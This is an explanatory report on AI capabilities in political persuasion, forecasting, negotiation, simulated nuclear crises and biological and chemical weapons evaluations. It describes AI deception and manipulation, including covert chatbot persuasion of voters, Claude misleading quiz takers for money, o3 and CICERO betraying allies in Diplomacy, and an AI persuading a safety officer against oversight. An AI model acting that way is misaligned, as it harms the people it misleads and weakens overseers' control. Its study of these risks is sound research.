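A campaign can persuade only the people it reaches. If 5% of voters have a conversation with a model, and it raises a candidate's support among them by 3 percentage points, the candidate's support in the whole electorate rises by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points. If all those votes come from the opponent, the candidate's lead grows by 0.3 points, which would change the result only in a very close race.

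Even 5% is ambitious. Candidates in the 2026 US midterms used AI to text voters, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. But most people ignore the texts. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a partner at one of the firms selling the service estimates that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which is between 0.5% and 2% of recipients. A 3-point shift among 2% of the electorate would be a 0.06-point shift across the whole electorate.

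The effect also fades. If a third of it remains after a month, a campaign that talks to people in early October keeps 0.05 points of its 0.15-point gain by election day in November. It would do better to wait until the last week, but voters are then hearing from everyone else too. Rival campaigns can use the same models, and if both sides reach the same voters with equally good ones, much of the effect should cancel out. In that case, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the advantage passes to the companies that build the models and decide which positions the models argue for.

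Finally, people have to vote. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot called BallotBot, which used the official voter guide to answer questions about the state's November 2024 referendums. It improved voters' ability to answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted, or which way. BallotBot was not designed to persuade, so the study provides little evidence about partisan chatbots, but it suggests that talking with an AI about an election does not by itself get people to vote.

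But text messages may be unnecessary if voters already talk to AI every day. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week in early 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, and Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10–15% use them to learn about elections. If the same 3-point shift occurred among 15% of voters, it would amount to 0.45 points overall. An everyday assistant, or an AI companion that someone confides in, could also return to a subject many times and would benefit from the user's trust.

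Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested much of this reply in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, these effects would correspond to 1 and 21 points.

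Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Being in this group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who had one was about 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations. That is still a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is weaker than a sustained argument. Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden persuasion had weeks to wear off.

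Participants also rated the persuading chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot push harder would probably persuade more people but would be easier to catch, since anyone can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and compare the answers.

Users seldom bring up elections themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, a person who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks.

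The experiment is not conclusive, though, because Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. Four weeks of planning trips and checking facts is also a much weaker relationship than years of confiding in a companion. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that familiarity can also make a persuader less effective, since quiz takers followed the models less as the quiz went on.

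A tiny effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If half the electorate used one company's assistant, and hidden persuasion shifted users' votes by the 1 point that Velez and colleagues estimated, the total would shift by 0.5 points, more than three times the shift in the 5% example. However, that estimate's margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and views on most issues in a national election are more entrenched than views on basic income. Mass persuasion by AI could plausibly tip a close election, but these experiments give little reason to think that it could reliably decide elections.

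### Opinions, actions and interests

Agreeing with a statement requires no effort or sacrifice, but an AI system working against human oversight would need people to act, perhaps in ways that are bad for them.

Models can get people to act, at least when the action is easy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk with UK adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, which people could sign with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The fact-heavy prompt, which had changed opinions so effectively, produced the fewest signatures of eight strategies. The models changed the opinions of people who had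 not supported the cause, but mostly got signatures from people who already did.

In the last experiment with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence. Talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

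Giving part of an unexpected pound to a good cause does little harm to a person's interests. Liu and colleagues' quiz comes closer to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their interests, because participants earned money for correct answers and the persuader often argued for the wrong one. People got 70% of the questions right on their own, 62% when a person was misleading them and 55% when Claude was. So a model can cost people money by deceiving them about the facts, and it does this better than an ordinary person with a financial incentive. It also loses credibility faster. After a participant had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the share of questions on which they followed Claude fell from 73% to 61%, while human persuaders saw no such drop.

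These people did not know that they were acting against their interests. None of these experiments tested whether people who understand the consequences can be persuaded to give up a job, break the law or hand over a password.

Persuading a few decision-makers may matter more for loss of control than persuading millions of voters. The difficulty of getting voters' attention protects elections, but it does not protect a safety officer whose job is to read an agent's reports. Expertise offers some protection, but perhaps not much. The models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Procedures are a better defence. An institution can limit an agent to a short written case and give staff time to check each claim before anyone decides. This would remove the speed and volume that gave the models their lead over the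 debaters.

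## Forecasting, bargaining and managing crises

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the issue, the side and the listener, and the model only had to argue. A political strategist has to make those choices. Suppose a party leader whose party holds 48 of the 100 seats in a parliament wants to pass a budget. She first has to predict how members outside her party would respond to different offers. Then she has to choose an offer, knowing that a new road for one region might win three votes but lose two from her own party. Finally, she has to make a deal that the others trust her to keep, and then keep it, because she will need their votes again next year.

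Researchers have tested these three steps very unevenly. They have compared AI's predictions with those of people with proven forecasting records, but they have studied bargaining mostly in a board game and decision-making mostly in simulated crises, where nobody can say for certain which decision was right.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect record and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

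The US Senate elections of November 2026 give a real example. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares prices on Polymarket, a betting market, with the forecasts of superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. The Democrat won each of these three races:

| Race | Superforecasters' chance for the Democrat | Squared gap | Polymarket's chance | Squared gap |
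|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 0.230 | 43% | 0.325 |
| Michigan | 84% | 0.026 | 75% | 0.063 |
| Ohio | 85% | 0.023 | 74% | 0.068 |
| Average | | 0.093 | | 0.152 |

Across all 16 races that Good Judgment scored, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. These averages assume that the Democrat also won a close race in Alaska. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and 16 races on one night are weak evidence. In all three races in the table, the superforecasters were more confident in the Democrat than Polymarket was, so a modest national swing to the Republicans could have reversed the result.

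### AI systems against superforecasters

The longest-running comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, and half from prediction platforms. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported early Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. Its later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 points, about a year of progress, and the institute expected parity in November 2026.

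According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, a few months earlier than expected. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news, discards what is old or irrelevant, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. The system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before. Those questions are often about one-off events, so looking up a long data series helps less.

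Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline, since the superforecasters had made their predictions only once, in July 2024. The AI systems answer later questions, so comparing the two requires a statistical adjustment for differences in difficulty. Some of the superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that with new AI entries every two weeks, one would eventually beat the human score by luck. The institute acknowledged that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

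Participants see the platform's own ten-day-old price next to each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who copied that price would score 70.9 on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying it would have earned them a higher score. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system (76.6) and the superforecasters (75.6), who had also seen the prices, came closest to reliably beating it. A good score on these questions therefore mainly shows that a forecaster can improve a little on a crowd's estimate, which is useful but a narrower skill than forecasting from scratch.

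The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and bots more cleanly, because both answer the same questions in the same period and the bots cannot see the human forecasts. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 season. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them together. Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots, chosen for their performance on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 70% and it occurred, the bots scored −15.

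The table adds the summer season from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The third column gives each average as a shortfall in probability.

| Season | Bots' average score | Shortfall in the probability bots gave to what happened | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% | yes |
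| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 18% | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | no |

Bots closed most of the gap with professional forecasters in a single year. The best individual forecasters are still mostly human. Professionals took nine of the top ten individual places in spring but only six, including the first four, in summer. The spring bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although the samples were small.

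In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. The problem of correlated copies applies here too, and most of the extra bots were also worse than the ten.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest of about fifty questions, open to everyone. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

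Live contests like these deserve more trust than backtests, which use questions whose answers are already known. *AI Forecasting in 2026* discusses a backtest in which an AI scored 0.108, slightly better than the superforecaster median of 0.111. But in a backtest, a search tool can turn up articles written after the event. The researchers found such leaks in fewer than 2% of search results, but the AI's lead was so small that even a few leaks might explain it. In live contests, AI has caught up with excellent human forecasters, including a team of ten, but has not clearly passed them.

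### Is there a low ceiling?

AI may never surpass human experts at forecasting. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some human activities, including forecasting and persuasion, have a high "irreducible error" because chance plays a large part in the outcome. They think people are already close to the limit of how well these activities can be done. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

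The arithmetic of the Brier score shows what a limit would look like. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when q equals p. The first term remains however good the forecaster is. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 anyone can get by saying 50%. Someone who says 80% has an expected score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse than the perfect forecaster's.

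Differences that small are hard to detect. On a single question of this kind, the gap between the perfect forecaster's score and the other's has a standard deviation of about 0.09, nine times its average. The expected lead would reach twice its standard error after roughly 340 independent questions. Metaculus had 99 in spring, so a bot could be noticeably better than the professionals and still finish a season with a similar score.

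Most of the disagreement is about the true chance, which the formula does not determine. Except perhaps for some physical processes, an event has a chance of 0.7 only relative to certain information. A forecaster who knows that a minister has privately decided to resign can put the chance of resignation at 99%, when someone relying on newspapers could justify only 70%. Some of what looks like chance may be predictable from information that nobody has had time to read and put together.

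In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers the best evidence for a low ceiling on forecasting accuracy, a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-authored. It found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. Alexander replies that leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games uncertain, whereas nobody designs world politics that way. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated the point about leagues and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the markets' advantage was still small. Alexander's comparison with politics is harder to answer. Good forecasters improved on a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 Brier points in the football data, but Metaculus professionals improve on it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions, so the limit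 in football does not carry over to politics.

Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast much better than the best people. He estimates how much better by analogy with past advances, including chess computers' lead over grandmasters. If a good prediction market puts an event at 50% and the event will happen, he expects the best possible AI to say between 54% and 62% on average. He calls the arithmetic rough, and the analogies are loose. For a well-calibrated forecaster, one whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, this would mean a Brier score (where lower is better) of between 0.23 and 0.19 on such questions, instead of 0.25. Even the low estimate is an improvement of 0.02, slightly more than the gap between superforecasters and the best models before that gap closed.

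Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but it could still fail soon. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, lists it among the predictions that events have already falsified or soon will. The bots' recent scores fit a ceiling just above human level and a continuing rise that is only now passing that level equally well, and two seasons of scores are too few to show which is right. The prediction is also hard to falsify, because Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how large a lead would count as meaningful, or whether better calibration alone would qualify.

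AI could be much more useful to a strategist than a human team even if its accuracy hit a ceiling. As *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out, hiring superforecasters to study a question costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas a bot can answer at once. A party leader could ask for a forecast about every member of parliament every morning.

She would mostly need conditional forecasts, though, such as how a particular member will vote if she offers the road. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year ago and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, and would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Members who are offered roads may be the ones who were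 already wavering, so a high rate of support among them would not prove that roads win votes. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, a gap that matters especially for control of AI. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, during the year.

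### Bargaining in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack usually needs another player's support, and no promise is binding, so the game rewards both making alliances and judging when an ally is about to break one.

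In 2022 researchers at Meta described an AI called CICERO in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*. It joined a language model to a separate planning engine:

1. A model that had learned from human games predicted each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far.
2. The planning engine revised those predictions, taking into account what each player stood to gain, and chose CICERO's own orders.
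3. The language model received these orders, together with the ones CICERO wanted from the other player, and wrote a message that fitted them.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

When a reply arrived, the process began again. The planning step balanced winning against playing like a human. In simplified form, the engine chose a set of orders with probability proportional to H × e^(V/λ), where H is the probability that a human would choose those orders, V is their expected value and λ sets how closely the engine follows human habits. Suppose a cautious move has a value of 0.1 and people choose it 80% of the time, while a bold move has a value of 0.3 and people choose it 20% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the engine would choose the bold move about 65% of the time. A planner that ignored H would play well against copies of itself but would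 misjudge human allies, who would not expect its moves.

CICERO played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It averaged 25.8% of the available points, about double its opponents' average, and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. This is a strong result against regular players, but it doesn't show that CICERO could beat the best in the world. The short rounds also favoured CICERO because it could write to six people at once.

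CICERO's success owed more to planning than to communication. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games with people and found that CICERO consistently outplayed them but was still weak at persuasion and deception. It was also sometimes an unreliable ally. In a game described in *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), CICERO, playing France, arranged with Germany to attack England and then promised to protect England.

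General-purpose models now play the game without a special planning engine. When Alex Duffy of the media company Every had 18 of them compete in 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived the others. In one game it won Claude Opus 4's cooperation by offering a four-way draw, which the game did not allow, and later betrayed it. This shows that a model can carry out a deception over many turns. The result is weak evidence of how such a model would do against experienced people, since all the players were AI systems and some were remarkably trusting.

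Negotiations over money or contracts are closer to ordinary politics. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that followed instructions written by people. Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share of the value being negotiated. Because the agents were again competing only with each other, the results help to rank negotiating styles but don't show whether an AI would get a better deal than a professional negotiator.

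### Simulated crises

Crisis games test whether a model can make decisions under pressure. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each lead an imaginary country for 14 turns, with actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences after each turn. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers suggested this may be because writing about international relations deals mostly with how conflicts get worse. The models are long out of date, and because no people played, the study could not show whether human leaders would have done better.

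*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in teams on the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices agreed considerably with the experts', but could be more aggressive and varied with the model and the instructions. When a model had to simulate the discussion within a team, its simulated experts agreed with one another far too easily. Telling it that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their decisions. This insensitivity to the players' personalities is a serious weakness in a strategist, who has to predict how particular people will act. However, the study measured how similar the decisions were and did not assess whose were better.

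In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Their reasoning was much more sophisticated than that of earlier models. They considered what the opponent believed, signalled intentions they did not mean to carry out, and assessed how well they could predict the other side. Yet at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give way, even when losing badly. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

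The models were responding to a written scenario and nobody actually died, so the 95% does not measure the chance that an AI would start a nuclear war. The result about threats is better evidence of skill, because a good crisis manager makes threats that work or finds a way to avoid making them. The models could describe an opponent's thinking at length and still provoke the response they were trying to prevent. Human leaders have done that too, and Payne's games do not show whether they do it more or less often than the models.

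### What the games leave out

Players of the board game Diplomacy all know the rules and see the same board, whereas participants in a real dispute may disagree about what the rules are. A government can call an early election, challenge a law in court or bring in a party that nobody had thought would be involved. A model that is excellent at weighing a list of options may still fail to notice one that is missing from the list. Much of the important information in a real dispute is also private, such as how ill a president is or what a general would refuse to do.

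Politics also plays out over much longer periods than CICERO's games. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* includes planning and gathering resources over years in its account of strategic skill, along with predicting people and building coalitions. CICERO's opponents did not know who it was, so they could not hold a broken promise against it in the next game. Politicians bargain with the same people for decades, and a reputation for keeping their word makes later deals easier to reach. An AI agent would have trouble building such a reputation if its developer replaced the model every few months. Long-term strategic skill is also hard to train, because it may take years to learn whether a strategy worked.

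A player in a game also has the authority to carry out its moves. An AI agent cannot sign a treaty, vote in a parliament or lawfully command an army, so it has to act through someone who can. This is an obstacle for an agent working alone, but less of one if a leader already follows the agent's advice, because the leader then supplies the authority, the reputation and much of the private information.

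The games leave out some of AI's advantages too. An agent in real politics could read every bill and committee transcript, and negotiate with hundreds of people at once, whereas CICERO had only six opponents.

No published study appears to have tested AI against working political strategists, such as campaign managers, party whips or diplomats, at their own work. Lamparth's experts had similar backgrounds, but nobody scored the quality of their decisions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares three AI systems' forecasts for six events with an expert survey, but gives no accuracy scores. A proper test would give an AI and an experienced negotiator the same brief in separate, comparable disputes, with real stakes and people who could walk away. It would then follow the agreements long enough to see whether they held.

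## Designing biological and chemical weapons

Skill at biological design should be easier to judge than skill at political strategy, because a laboratory can often find out within weeks whether a protein does what its designer intended, while a political strategy may take years to succeed or fail. Weapons are an exception, because responsible researchers don't build them to test a design. Developers and independent testers use substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and designs for harmless molecules.

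These substitutes measure different abilities, which people often confuse. A model may answer questions that experts find hard, help a novice do something that specialists already know how to do, or create a working design that no expert has produced. Only the last would mean surpassing expert weapons designers. Helping novices could still be catastrophic, even though it only spreads existing expertise.

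### Answering experts' questions

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed, and many include images. Virologists answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, and got 22.1% right on average. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right and beat 94% of the virologists.

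The virologists' score of 22% understates their knowledge, because each question lists several statements and a correct answer has to pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones. If each question had five statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would get only 0.74⁵ ≈ 22% of the questions right. A score of 61%, about the highest so far, would require judging 91% of statements correctly. On these assumptions, the best models still have a large lead, making about a third as many mistakes as the virologists.

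The 61% comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an assessment of OpenAI's newest model by a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than how much help the public can get from it. GPT-6.2 Astra did equally well on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass by exploiting clues in the wording. But it scored only about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biology.

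Differences of a few points on the VCT mean little. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

Critics object that such exams reward textbook knowledge. OpenAI designed another test, TroubleshootingBench, partly to avoid this. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, altered any that came from publications, and introduced realistic mistakes for others to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, compared with an 80th-percentile score of 36.4% among 12 independent experts with PhDs.

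Models have evidently learned some of the tacit knowledge that specialists acquire through practice, or at least the part that people can put into words. Finding a fault in a written account is easier than noticing it in the lab, where nobody has picked out the relevant details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives VCT results for another new model, accordingly treats the test as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

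Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) compared language models with chemists on a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities of large language models against the expertise of chemists*. The best models outperformed the best chemists in the study on average, but they failed some basic tasks and were often overconfident.

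### Helping people write plans

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. In a written-plan trial, some participants use a model and others have only the internet. Experts then grade the plans, and nobody does laboratory work.

Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. The UK's AI Security Institute found a larger effect in its trends report, where people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure if they had AI help.

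A plan can score well and still contain an error that would ruin it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported two further trials, with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the online summary *Section 2*, virology plans written with the model contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If such failures occurred independently, the chance that a plan had none would have risen tenfold, from e^(−6.6), about 0.1%, to e^(−4.3), about 1.4%, but nearly all the plans would still fail. In the other trial, on catastrophic scenarios, no participant produced a plan that both relied heavily on the model's contribution and looked likely to succeed.

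Later models have been more useful to experts. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a panel of specialists working through misuse scenarios with a version of the model without safety training to make it refuse. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields, and no expert on the panel gave it a 4.

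The specialists rated most of the scenarios they developed with the model as feasible. When Anthropic's science fellows tried a similar exercise, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The model's plans were optimistic, some of its figures turned out to be guesses, and it sometimes got the scale wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught these mistakes, while others built on them. This is somewhat reassuring about novices, but less so about governments, which can hire people with the knowledge to catch such mistakes.

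AI can replace some specialised training, though. In another exercise, teams of biologists and people skilled at using AI had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of teams with a plant-disease specialist from those of teams with a general microbiologist, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists still had a small advantage because they noticed technical trade-offs that the model had missed. There were only five teams, and each included a biologist with a PhD, so the result is weak evidence about people without scientific training.

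Results for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, were similar. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing its users' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The users had 16 hours, or two working days, so the estimate implies that the model made them more than seven times faster. But it improved the plans much less than it sped up writing them. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

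### The thresholds for stronger safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI each set two main thresholds for biological and chemical risk. The lower ones concern help with weapons or harms that specialists already understand, and the higher ones concern new weapons.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | CB-2: help with novel weapons at the level of a world-leading expert or top research team | CB-1 safeguards apply; CB-2 not crossed |
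| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice to create severe biological harm | Critical: helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | High reached; Critical not reached |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

Developers have applied the lower thresholds as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help. The following month, Fortune reported that OpenAI had warned its coming models could enable people with no scientific background to create dangerous agents. OpenAI then treated both ChatGPT agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. It acknowledged, in wording recorded by the tracking site ConductAtlas, that it lacked "definitive evidence"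 that its model could meaningfully help a novice. Bengio and colleagues found that several companies made similar decisions in 2025. A High rating is therefore weaker evidence that a model can help novices than the label suggests.

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the higher threshold, CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic released the public version, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, because a dangerous request can look the same as ordinary medical research. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company reduced the blocking by about 85% in August but still barred sensitive work in virology and toxicology. When Anthropic released the less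 restricted Mythos 5.2, it said that biomedical organisations can now apply to use it.

Such safeguards come in layers. The model may refuse a request, and separate software may block it, but either layer can fail. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate software switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

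### How generative models propose and rank designs

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences, and no laboratory could test more than a tiny fraction of them. A generative biology model learns patterns from natural sequences, much as a language model learns from text, and proposes new sequences that follow those patterns. Other software ranks these candidates by their predicted shape or some other property the designer wants. Scientists make and test the most promising ones, then use the results to improve the next round.

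The same approach works for small molecules, including toxic ones. In an early demonstration, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues altered their company's drug-discovery software to select for toxicity instead of against it. In less than six hours, it listed 40,000 molecules that scored as sufficiently toxic, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules.

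The researchers made none of the molecules, so the number of working poisons on the list is unknown. A toxicity model extrapolates from molecules that people have already tested, and its predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar ones. Ranking makes this worse, because molecules whose toxicity the model has overestimated rise to the top of a long list. Even a correct prediction doesn't show whether anyone could manufacture a molecule, keep it stable or expose people to it. The demonstration is good evidence that finding candidates had become easy, but a lack of candidates was probably never the main obstacle for someone who could have used a known weapon.

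Better evidence of new design comes from bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used AI to write complete genomes modelled on a small virus that is harmless to people. They tested about 300 designs and obtained 16 working viruses. Some grew faster than the natural virus, and a mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one.

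No expert had written these working genomes, but specialists chose the natural template, trained the model further on related viruses, set the criteria for selecting candidates and ran the experiments. The template also has one of the smallest genomes of any virus. The study shows that specialised AI can extend what expert biologists can design, which is far short of a general-purpose agent designing a human disease.

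General-purpose models have also started to design proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reported in November that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets in laboratory tests. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to the news site UA.News (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026). That rate is useful when each test is cheap, because testing 20 designs gives a 1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90% chance of at least one success if designs succeed independently.

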